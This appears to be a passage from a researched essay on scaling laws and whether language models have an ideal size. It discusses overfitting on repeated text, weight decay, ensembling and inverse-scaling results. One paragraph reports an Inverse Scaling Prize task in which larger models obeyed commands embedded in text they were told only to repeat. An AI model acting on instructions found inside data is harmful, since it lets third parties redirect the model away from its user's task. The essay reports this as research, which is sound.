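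Training one design of model on texts with very different statistics would help to settle this. The exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 are a start, but the gap between them is very small after allowing for the stated errors. The two groups also study different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues gave their models limited text and plenty of training, while Liu mainly considers a single pass through the data, in which text and training time increase together. Liu infers that developers need extra training steps more than new text, as long as the text is good and varied. On Cagnetta and colleagues' account, extra steps can't reveal a correlation too faint to show up in the text.

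*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) describes how hard it is for a model to learn the right probabilities when many next tokens are plausible, a curse that calls for more parameters. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the next word could be "mat", "floor" or "couch". In the paper's analysis of a model's final layer, a context with k equally likely continuations takes about k times as much capacity to store as a context with only one, and it takes longer to learn.

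### Slow returns

Critics of scaling would have a much better case if they gave up the claim that there is an ideal size and argued instead that, because of the curse of dimensionality, larger models improve too slowly to be worth building.

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) compares language models with the computer simulations that scientists use. A simulation that divides a d-dimensional space into a grid of G points has an error of about G^(−p/d), where p describes the accuracy of the method. The error falls more slowly as d grows, which is Bellman's problem and the reason scientists rarely use grids in more than three dimensions. For problems with more dimensions, they use random sampling. Its error with G samples falls as G^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples.

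For language models, Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.1, which is more favorable to scaling than the 2020 estimates. Even so, cutting the error tenfold would require 10^10 times the resources. They conclude that making language models reliable enough for science by scaling them up is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

Their "wall" is a steep rise in the resources that scaling requires, and they don't claim that larger models get worse. They acknowledge that the 2020 results show no sign of overfitting over almost six powers of ten. They also note how well language models cope with high dimensions. If a text of 100 words is a point in 1,000 dimensions, a grid method would need p = 100 to match an exponent of 0.1, a value they call unimaginable.

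The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about compute in a 2025 interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*. He says that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, which he calls "quite bad scaling". This matches the 2020 study's exponent for compute of about 0.05, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2^20, or about a million.

Such figures depend on whether the total loss or only its reducible part is halved. Under the 2020 fit, halving the loss by adding parameters alone takes about 9,000 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.076)). But that fit assumes no irreducible loss. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, irreducible loss makes up 1.82 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, so no increase in model size or training text could halve the total. The reducible part can still shrink, and it does so much faster than the total loss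 does under the 2020 fit.

| Quantity to halve | Fit | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss, by adding parameters | Kaplan and colleagues | about 9,000 times the parameters |
| Loss due to limited size | Hoffmann and colleagues, original or refitted | 7 to 8 times the parameters |
| Whole loss, by adding compute | Kaplan and colleagues | about a million times the compute |
| All loss above the irreducible part | Hoffmann and colleagues, refitted | about 49 times the compute |

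The last row assumes that the developer splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and text. On that fit, a million times as much compute would remove over 90% of the reducible loss, whereas by Ord's figure it would remove half of the total loss.

The critics can reply that 49 times the compute is a lot for a small improvement. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss due to limited size is about 0.08. Halving that part takes more than 500 billion parameters and lowers the total loss by 0.04, which is equivalent to giving the correct token about 4% more probability on average. Halving it again takes almost 4 trillion parameters and lowers the total loss by another 0.02.

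It is hard to tell from the loss whether a gain like that is small in practice. Coveney and Succi themselves say the loss isn't a true measure of error, because a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often has no consequences. Ord thinks the relationship between loss and usefulness has been surprisingly favourable. He estimates that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again. With an exponent of 0.05, each step would have lowered the loss by only about 19%, yet each new model felt far more capable than the one before.

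Slow returns give a developer a reason to stop adding parameters. Suppose the amount of training text is fixed, each parameter costs the same amount to train, and the developer can put a price on each reduction in loss. The best size is then the one at which adding another parameter costs as much as the resulting drop in loss is worth. But test loss is still falling at that size, and the best size changes with prices. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, cutting the cost per parameter to a tenth would make the best size about 5.5 times larger.

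## What happens when the training data is fixed

The most direct way to test whether a learning problem has an ideal model size is to train larger and larger models on the same text and see whether test loss starts to rise. Ordinary training hardly tests this, because a language model usually reads each token about once. It has to predict each token before training on it, as it would with test text. Memorising a passage doesn't lower the training loss, because the passage never comes up again.

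When a developer trains a model on the same text for more than one pass, or epoch, the model can lower its training loss by recalling what it read earlier, including misprints. A larger model can memorise more, so if extra parameters do harm, the harm should be easiest to see when a large model trains on a small text for many epochs.

Most developers stay far from these conditions. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compiled figures for 257 models with published sizes and amounts of training text. Among ordinary models, the median was about 1,040 training tokens per parameter for those with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 billion to 100 billion. The same paper tested repetition with only 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, and test loss was still falling after four epochs.

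### How much a model can memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information a model can store. The researchers trained small transformers on random strings, choosing each token from 2,048 equally likely possibilities. The strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict their tokens better than chance only by memorizing them. Each token carries 11 bits of information, since 2^11 is 2,048. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, identifying it takes only one more bit, so the model must have stored the other 10.

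The models memorised small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is enough for about 330 million random tokens. Real text takes less space because much of it is predictable. A test loss of 2.1 corresponds to about 3 bits per token, so the same model could store the unpredictable part of about 1.2 billion tokens. With 1,000 training tokens per parameter, it would be trained on a trillion tokens, more than 800 times as many as it could memorise.

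The figure of 3.6 depends on what the model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels. At that rate, the same model would hold only 100 megabytes.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on varying amounts of real text. Test loss rose as the information in the text approached a model's capacity, then fell quickly once it exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model without room for every passage has to save space by using patterns that many passages share. This is double descent again, but with the amount of data changing instead of the model size. It suggests that overfitting is a danger mainly when a model is large enough to store most of its training text, and models trained in the ordinary way are too small to do so.

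### Early results with repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) published the first large study of repeated training data, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments, they fixed the text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and number of epochs. In another, they fixed the model size and compute and replaced more and more of the new text with repeats.

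Repeating the training data a few times did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a test loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass over 178 billion different tokens.

To describe how repeated text loses value, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

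D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of new text, and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 epochs of new text.

They discounted parameters in the same way once a model was larger than the compute-optimal size for a single epoch, with a constant of only about 5.3. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal size is about 7 million parameters. The formula counts at most 44 million parameters, however large the model is, so extra parameters soon stop helping, although they never do harm.

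In experiments with 100 million tokens, the loss was lowest after roughly 20 to 60 epochs with 140 million to 420 million parameters, which is 20 to 60 times the optimal number of parameters for a single epoch. Increasing both further raised the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues left this rise out of their formula because they thought suitable regularisation could prevent it. They also read the results of Kaplan and colleagues as showing that too many parameters can raise the loss even when training stops early.

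These runs are evidence for an ideal size only under standard regularisation, because they all used a weight decay of 0.1, a common default.

The steep discount on extra parameters was probably a mistake. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) noticed that the formula's basic constants came from the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues and fitted Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs poorly. When they estimated those constants from Muennighoff's runs instead, the constant for extra parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which removes almost all of the discount. The new estimate left out the same outlying runs as the original, so it doesn't explain away the rise in loss.

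### Stronger weight decay

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested whether better regularisation would remove the rise. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal size for that much text is 10 million parameters, so their largest model was 140 times too big. If Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter applies, about 250 million parameters are enough to store all the unpredictable information in the text, and three of the four models had more than that.

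At first they kept weight decay at 0.1 and chose the best learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. Alone, these results would suggest that the ideal size for a model trained on 200 million tokens is around 600 million parameters.

Kim and colleagues then also tuned weight decay. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest. The usual setting is 0.1, so 3.2 is about 30 times higher. In the usual training software, weight decay shrinks every parameter at each step by a fraction equal to the weight decay times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, a setting of 0.1 shrinks parameters by 0.01% per step, and 3.2 shrinks them by 0.32%. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it back up, and a pattern that appears in thousands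 of passages does this far more often than a single misprint.

With the new settings, loss fell at every increase in size, as the theorems on tuned regularisation predict for much simpler models. The four results fit the formula

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model roughly halves the distance to 3.43, which is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained in this way. The model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of that floor. One ten times larger would remove about nine tenths of what is left, and after that there is almost nothing to gain.

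The floor is extrapolated from four model sizes, using a formula with three adjustable constants. The estimate changed by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with different random seeds. Like the Chinchilla formula, this one can't turn upwards, so the fit doesn't rule out a rise at 10 billion or 100 billion parameters. The experiment does show that the rise between 600 million and 1.4 billion came from the training settings.

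Kim and colleagues' largest model did better than all the others, which is evidence that heavy weight decay doesn't just turn a large model into a small one. A supporter of the ideal-size argument might say that it does, and Muennighoff and colleagues themselves mention deleting the excess parameters as an extreme form of regularisation. But if regularisation had only made the largest model effectively smaller, that model would only have matched a smaller one.

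Other training settings affect the results. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) varied the batch size and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of repeats for each one. Smaller batches could reach a lower loss on the same text. An apparent ideal model size may therefore be due to a setting that nobody tuned.

Changing what the model has to predict can also delay overfitting. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage, so its prediction task changes each time it sees the same text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained one with 1 billion parameters for 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens, and its performance was still improving. In longer runs of up to 1,000 epochs, such models eventually overfitted, and larger ones did so sooner.

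Much of their advantage seems to have come from weak regularisation in the ordinary models used for comparison. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained both kinds with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the second comparison is roughly a tie.)

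### Averaging several models

The floor of 3.43 applies to a single model trained on the text directly. Kim and colleagues went below it by ensembling, which means they trained several models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text, then averaged the outputs. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the estimated loss of one infinitely large model.

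| Training method, with 200 million tokens | Test loss |
|---|---|
| One model, standard weight decay, best size | 3.75 |
| One model, tuned weight decay, infinitely large (estimate) | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters (estimate) | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for ensembling (estimate) | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many models, each infinitely large (estimate) | 3.17 |

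Ensembles likely help partly because averaging cancels errors specific to a single training run. Kim and colleagues also point to a theory in which each model learns only some of the useful features of the data, and different models learn different ones. The best ensemble settings give this some support. They use more epochs and less weight decay than the best single-model settings, so each member overfits more, but the average is better.

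An ensemble still uses more parameters, since a developer has to run every member. But Kim and colleagues transferred most of the gain to a small model. They generated new text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a fresh model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained directly. It also beat 3.43, the estimated loss of an infinitely large single model, so that estimate is a limit on one way of training rather than on what a model can learn from the text.

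NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest run by Q Labs, has pushed this approach further. Entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss wins. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, reached a loss that a standard model would need 1 billion tokens to reach. SourcePulse's *slowrun*, a summary of the project's code, mentions heavily regularised models with 2.7 billion parameters, or 27 for every token of training text. The contest isn't a controlled comparison of sizes, because entrants change many things at once. But these entrants were free to use models of any size to minimise loss, and they chose very large ones for the amount of text they had.

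### Formulas that include overfitting

Some newer scaling laws allow loss to rise with size. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest of their formulas adds one term to Chinchilla's:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

D counts every token the model reads, including repeats. The last term is a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of repeats, R, and the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. The constant P measures how badly a given training method overfits. With a single epoch, R is zero and the formula is the same as Chinchilla's.

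For a fixed text and a fixed number of repeats, the penalty creates an ideal size:

N\* = (αAU/(PR))^(1/(1+α))

When α is about 0.35, doubling the training text raises the ideal size by about two thirds. Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut P by about 70%, which by itself would make the ideal size about 2.4 times larger. So in this formula, stronger regularisation raises the ideal size but does not eliminate it.

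Lovelace and colleagues used a more detailed version of the formula to choose models, then trained those models to check its predictions. The table shows their results for 250 million tokens. As with loss, lower perplexity is better.

| Compute | Perplexity with weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity with weight decay 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 23.38 (350 million parameters, 6 epochs) | 22.93 (350 million, 6 epochs) |
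| 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 22.91 (700 million, 5 epochs) | 21.66 (550 million, 6 epochs) |
| 10^19 FLOP | 23.13 (3 billion, 2 epochs) | 20.34 (1 billion, 6 epochs) |

With standard weight decay, a model with 3 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 700 million, despite using twice as much compute. The difference in loss is only about 0.01, which could be chance, but the extra parameters clearly did not help. With stronger weight decay, the larger models kept improving.

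Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, report the clearest ideal size in the recent work. They compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on an equal amount of new text. The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on the number of repeats multiplied by N/U, the same combination as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. Making a model ten times larger, with the same text and number of epochs, multiplied this extra loss by about 12.

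From these results they calculated the best combination of size and epochs for a given amount of text. For 500 million tokens, it was 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and for 1 billion, 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Within the range they tested, any more compute than this raised the predicted loss, however they divided it between size and epochs.

But Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or any similar regularisation, and they say the minimum depends on the training recipe. They also suggest that models larger than any in that set of experiments might do better if trained for fewer epochs. They therefore found an ideal size only for unregularised training, and even that size rises by about 80% when the amount of text doubles.

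They also trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. Results like this show that a larger model overfits after fewer epochs, but it may already have reached a lower loss by then, so the results aren't evidence that larger models do worse on fixed data.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs separately for each of 20 combinations of model size and text. Their models had 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the texts had 100 million to 400 million tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every size. In their results, larger models gained more from it. They proposed a formula that allows for this:

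L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The term with N dominates when the model is small relative to its text, so extra text makes little difference, while the term with U dominates when the model is large, so extra parameters make little difference. The constant ρ determines how sharp the transition is. For any fixed text, the loss falls towards a floor as the model grows, and more text lowers the floor.

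This formula's typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for Chinchilla's. It also fitted Kim and colleagues' results about five times more closely than Chinchilla's. The loss it predicts never rises with model size, so such a small error makes an ideal size unlikely among the models Xu and colleagues trained. They lowered the loss further by also training the models on text with some tokens hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. This reduced the loss by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, so better regularisation again helped the larger models most.

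These experiments suggest that the ideal model size for a fixed text depends on the training recipe. An ideal size appears when regularisation is weak or absent, increases with weight decay, and disappears within the tested range when researchers tune weight decay for each model size. Even then, the benefit of extra parameters shrinks towards zero, because one model can learn only so much from a fixed text.

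### How small the experiments are

All of this evidence comes from models and datasets that are tiny by commercial standards. Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million tokens. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion and found that the advantage of their methods stayed roughly constant from 200 million tokens up, but their largest single model had 1.4 billion parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues used tens of billions of tokens in their largest runs, though only with standard weight decay. Morris and colleagues mention a commercial model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 9,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues' largest dataset.

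It is unclear how well weight decay would work at that scale, even when tuned. Finding out would be expensive, because Kim and colleagues had to search for good settings separately at each size, as did Xu and colleagues, and a developer can rarely afford to train a very large model many times.

Even the least favourable of these results would make the ideal model for a commercial training set very large. Chai and Xiong's optimum for 1 billion unique tokens has one parameter for every 3.4 tokens. At the same ratio, the ideal model for 15 trillion unique tokens would have over 4 trillion parameters. This extrapolates their result by a factor of 15,000, so the true figure could be very different. It also assumes that the developer uses no weight decay and repeats the whole text five or six times.

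## Tasks on which larger models do worse

Test loss is an average over every token in a collection of text, so a larger model can have a lower test loss and still do worse on a particular task. In one example from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the prompt is a request for a quote that ends in "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models tend to answer "fonder", while smaller models, which know the proverb less well, follow the instruction more often.

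The ideal-size argument could therefore still hold for some tasks, even if predicting text in general has no ideal model size.

### Reasoning over a knowledge graph

Wang, Panda and colleagues (2025) report the closest experimental match to this claim in *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?* They trained small transformers on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Washington, is the capital of, United States). The things in a graph are called entities, and the types of link between them are called relations. Some triples follow from others. For example, if Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, then Ann is Carl's grandmother.

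The models trained on an incomplete graph and then had to supply missing triples that followed from the ones they had seen. Each test question gave an entity and a relation and offered ten possible answers. The models had to choose an answer without writing out any steps, which researchers call implicit reasoning.

One graph came from Freebase, a large database of facts, and had 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with random ID numbers so that the models couldn't get clues from the wording. As the models grew, their loss on the training triples kept falling, but their loss on the missing triples fell and then rose. Accuracy dropped slightly in the larger models. Wang and colleagues concluded that the larger models were memorising too much.

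They then generated artificial graphs from random rules and changed one property at a time. The best model size rose with the number of triples, entities and relations, but the number of rules made little difference. Longer training lowered the best size until about 4,000 steps, after which it stayed roughly constant.

To predict the best size, they measured the complexity of each graph with a quantity they call graph search entropy. Imagine someone walking from entity to entity along the links. The measure takes the average information in one step of the walk, in bits, and multiplies it by the number of entities:

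S = M × (log₂ λ + r)

M is the number of entities. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which entities link to which, and the number of different routes with k steps grows roughly as λ^k. If the walker is equally likely to take any long route, each step carries log₂ λ bits of information about the next entity. The last term, r, is the average uncertainty about which type of relation the walker will follow.

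Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, each linked to eight others. Then λ is 8 and log₂ λ is 3 bits. If each link is equally likely to be any of four types, r is 2 bits, and the graph search entropy is 10,000 × (3 + 2), or 50,000 bits.

Across the artificial graphs, the best size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit, and a straight line explained 85% of the variation. Doubling the number of entities in the example would therefore raise the best size by about 6.2 million parameters. The line also predicted the best size well for the Freebase graph, which Wang and colleagues had not used to fit it.

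Other researchers had earlier estimated that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whereas 124 parameters per bit is only 0.008 bits per parameter. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning over facts takes far more capacity than memorising them, but note that the two figures measure information differently.

This is evidence of an ideal size, but the training conditions favour one. Every model trained without weight decay for 10,000 steps of 1,024 triples each, which is about 33 passes through the Freebase graph and about 100 through an artificial graph of 100,000 triples. Chai and Xiong also found an ideal size for repeated text without weight decay, and Kim and colleagues removed a similar rise in loss by tuning weight decay at each size. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, so the rise they found might disappear too.

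The models had between 0.3 million and 1.34 billion parameters. At Morris and colleagues' rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model needs fewer than a million parameters to store all 100,000 triples of an artificial graph, so most of the models had ample capacity to memorise them.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to natural text. When Wang and colleagues wrote the triples as English sentences, the trends became noisy. Random ID numbers prevent a model from using what it knows about one entity to guess facts about another, as it could with the names of two French cities. Wang and colleagues say that their results don't apply directly to training on a large collection of text.

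In a revised version of the paper, retitled *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues define the optimal size as the smallest one that brings the loss within a small margin of the best possible. Larger models can perform as well, and the U-shaped curve appears only after prolonged training. They also prove, under strong assumptions, that this minimum size grows in proportion to graph search entropy. The proof relies on a model needing enough capacity to represent the likely answers for every entity, and it gives no reason to expect extra capacity to do harm.

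Even the original result would not imply that the best size for a language model is small, because the best size rises with the complexity of the problem. At 124 parameters per bit, the best size for a graph with a billion entities and 5 bits per entity would be about 620 billion parameters. This figure is only an illustration, because it is far outside the range of the experiments.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

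In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger language models did worse. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. None met the criteria for a second prize or the grand prize of $100,000.

McKenzie and colleagues define inverse scaling as performance on a task that gets worse while the loss on ordinary text gets better. On this definition, inverse scaling can occur only if models are still improving at predicting text, so it isn't evidence that test loss has an ideal size. They suggest four causes:

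| Suspected cause | Winning tasks | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the training text override the prompt | 4 | After an instruction to redefine π as 462, the model says its first digit is 3 |
| The model imitates errors that people make | 1 | The model rejects a valid argument: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet |
| The real task resembles an easier one | 4 | The question is what a beagle is *not* a type of, and the model chooses "dog" |
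| Worked examples in the prompt are misleading | 2 | After examples in which every good bet won, the model calls a good bet bad because it lost |

Some of the tasks had flaws. In the task about valid arguments, the correct answer was always "Yes", so a model with a general tendency to say "No" would get everything wrong. This probably explains why accuracy fell from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones. The small models may have scored well without understanding the arguments.

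Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) at Google, in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the same tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, improved throughout on one, and got worse on the other four.

Wei and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A small model can't process the question about the beagle, so it answers at random and is right about half the time. A medium-sized model correctly classes a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for the word "not", so it is usually wrong. A large enough model also accounts for the "not" and answers correctly. If this is right, the middle size is the worst for this task rather than the ideal.

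On one contest task, mid-sized models did best. Models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Small models couldn't do this. Models trained with about 10^21 FLOP could, but larger ones began to obey the commands. This was also one of the four tasks on which PaLM got worse with size.

Adding a single worked example to the prompt changed the pattern on all four tasks, so that performance either stayed about the same across model sizes or fell and then rose again. When the example also showed the reasoning step by step, PaLM models of every size scored almost 100% on the task about valid arguments. But Wei and colleagues warn that a task isn't necessarily solved when performance starts rising with size, because the largest model often still did no better than the smallest.

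The results for GPT-4 were also mixed. It was nearly perfect on valid arguments, but on the task with altered quotes it did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. The contest shows that larger models can do worse on some tasks, but all of these models are now several years old, so it is poor evidence about which tasks would cause trouble today.

### Long answers

The contest was for tasks that would make larger models fail. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tests for the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks. The study compared 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Small models, with at most 10 billion parameters, did better than large ones on 115 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Large models did better on 715 problems.

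Hakim suspected that the large models were introducing errors by writing too much. To test this, Hakim gave seven of the models the 115 problems again with an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for a mathematical solution. The median answer from the large models shrank from 197 tokens to 78. Their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. This cut the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8.

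The effect varied between benchmarks. A negative number in the table means that the large models were ahead.

| Benchmark | Small models' lead with the usual prompt | Small models' lead with brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (scientific knowledge) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 23.5 | 24.3 |
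| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 13.1 | −7.7 |

Brevity didn't help on BoolQ, perhaps because those questions require a model to combine information from several sentences. Hakim suggests that large models learn to write at length when developers train them on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer longer answers.

The size of the improvement is doubtful. Hakim selected the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them with the usual prompt. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so almost any change of prompt might have raised the score. Testing a new prompt of normal length would have helped separate this from the effect of brevity. Hakim also chose large models that showed the problem strongly, and therefore calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

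The scoring may also have penalised long answers unfairly. The study limited answers to 512 tokens and counted an answer as wrong if the software couldn't find a final choice in it. A large model could thus have lost marks for a correct solution that was cut off at the limit. The paper is also inconsistent about its models, since the text mentions 11 with at least 70 billion parameters but the list contains only four.

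Still, the experiment changed only the prompt. If a 405-billion-parameter model solves a problem when the prompt requires it to be brief, its size didn't cause its earlier failure.

### Evidence from newer models

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recent models that can read both text and images, from four families and with about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. It compared every pair of models within a family on each type of question. The larger model did better in 74.8% of the 10,434 comparisons. In 375 comparisons, or 3.6%, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one.

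Some of the gaps were large. On jigsaw questions, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 30 billion scored 60%. The larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It uses about 3 billion, so by that count it is the smaller of the two. But an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters also did worse than the 4-billion model, by 22 points.

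With so many comparisons, some reversals must be due to chance. Only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Saxena and colleagues treat these tests as exploratory. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 13 types of question on which smaller models did better in at least three of the four families.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because models in the same family can also differ in their training data, later training and image-processing components. 87% of the affected accuracy curves both rose and fell as models grew, so there was usually no single size beyond which performance kept falling. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected fewer than half of the errors, so prompting was only part of the problem.

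Another example is context compression, in which a model condenses a long text into a shorter form for later use. *When Less is More* (2026) found that larger compressors did better on standard measures of reconstruction, but that smaller ones were more faithful to the original in later tests.

 This resembles a contest task in which larger models "corrected" misspelled sentences that they had instructions to copy exactly.

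Using more computation to answer a question can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how long models reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning rarely lowered accuracy on the old contest tasks. The researchers then wrote new tasks, including one in which models had to count two items in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% with little or no reasoning and about 85% to 90% with long reasoning. This resembles the problem with long answers in Hakim's study, but the parameter count stayed the same, so the result doesn't bear directly on model size.

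Outsiders cannot easily test whether the strongest current models still show inverse scaling with parameter count. Saxena and colleagues left out models with private weights because their parameter counts are unknown.

### Why the curse of dimensionality is not the cause

The studies point to several causes other than the curse of dimensionality: memorising instead of reasoning, imitating patterns and mistakes in the training text, and prompts that mislead a capable model.

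Memorisation comes closest to fitting the curse-of-dimensionality argument, because it depends on how much data a model has for its size. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments with knowledge graphs, the best model size grew roughly in proportion to the graph's complexity. They would not have found this linear relationship if each added parameter required exponentially more data.

Imitation is caused by almost the opposite of a data shortage. A model completes the proverb with "fonder" because it has learned the proverb well, and more text of the same kind would probably make it more likely to do so. Adding one worked example to the prompt, or asking for a short answer, could not make up for an exponential shortage of training data.

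## What developers' choices of model size show

A company that trains a leading language model stakes a great deal of money on its choice of parameter count. Supporters of scaling cite how much models have grown since 2020, while sceptics cite the period in 2023 and 2024 when they shrank. But the choice also depends on the price of computing, the speed customers expect and how soon a rival will release something better. Many companies keep their models' sizes secret, so some of the figures are estimates.

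### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. OpenAI has never confirmed the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Most people use the figure of 1.8 trillion, which The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives only as a reported size.

After GPT-4, the leading models got smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated from speed and price that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most about 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Using a model of serving costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that this could easily be off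 by a factor of two. Models with published sizes shrank too. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4.

Erdil gives several reasons for the change. Developers learned from Hoffmann and colleagues that they had been training models too large for their compute. The jump in demand after ChatGPT made cheap serving more important. Developers also began to have models reason at length before answering, which is faster and cheaper with a small model. They also used distillation, training a small model to match a larger one, for example on text the larger one wrote. None of these reasons implies that a larger model would have predicted text less well. Erdil expected sizes to rise again, partly because the correction to the scaling laws could happen only once.

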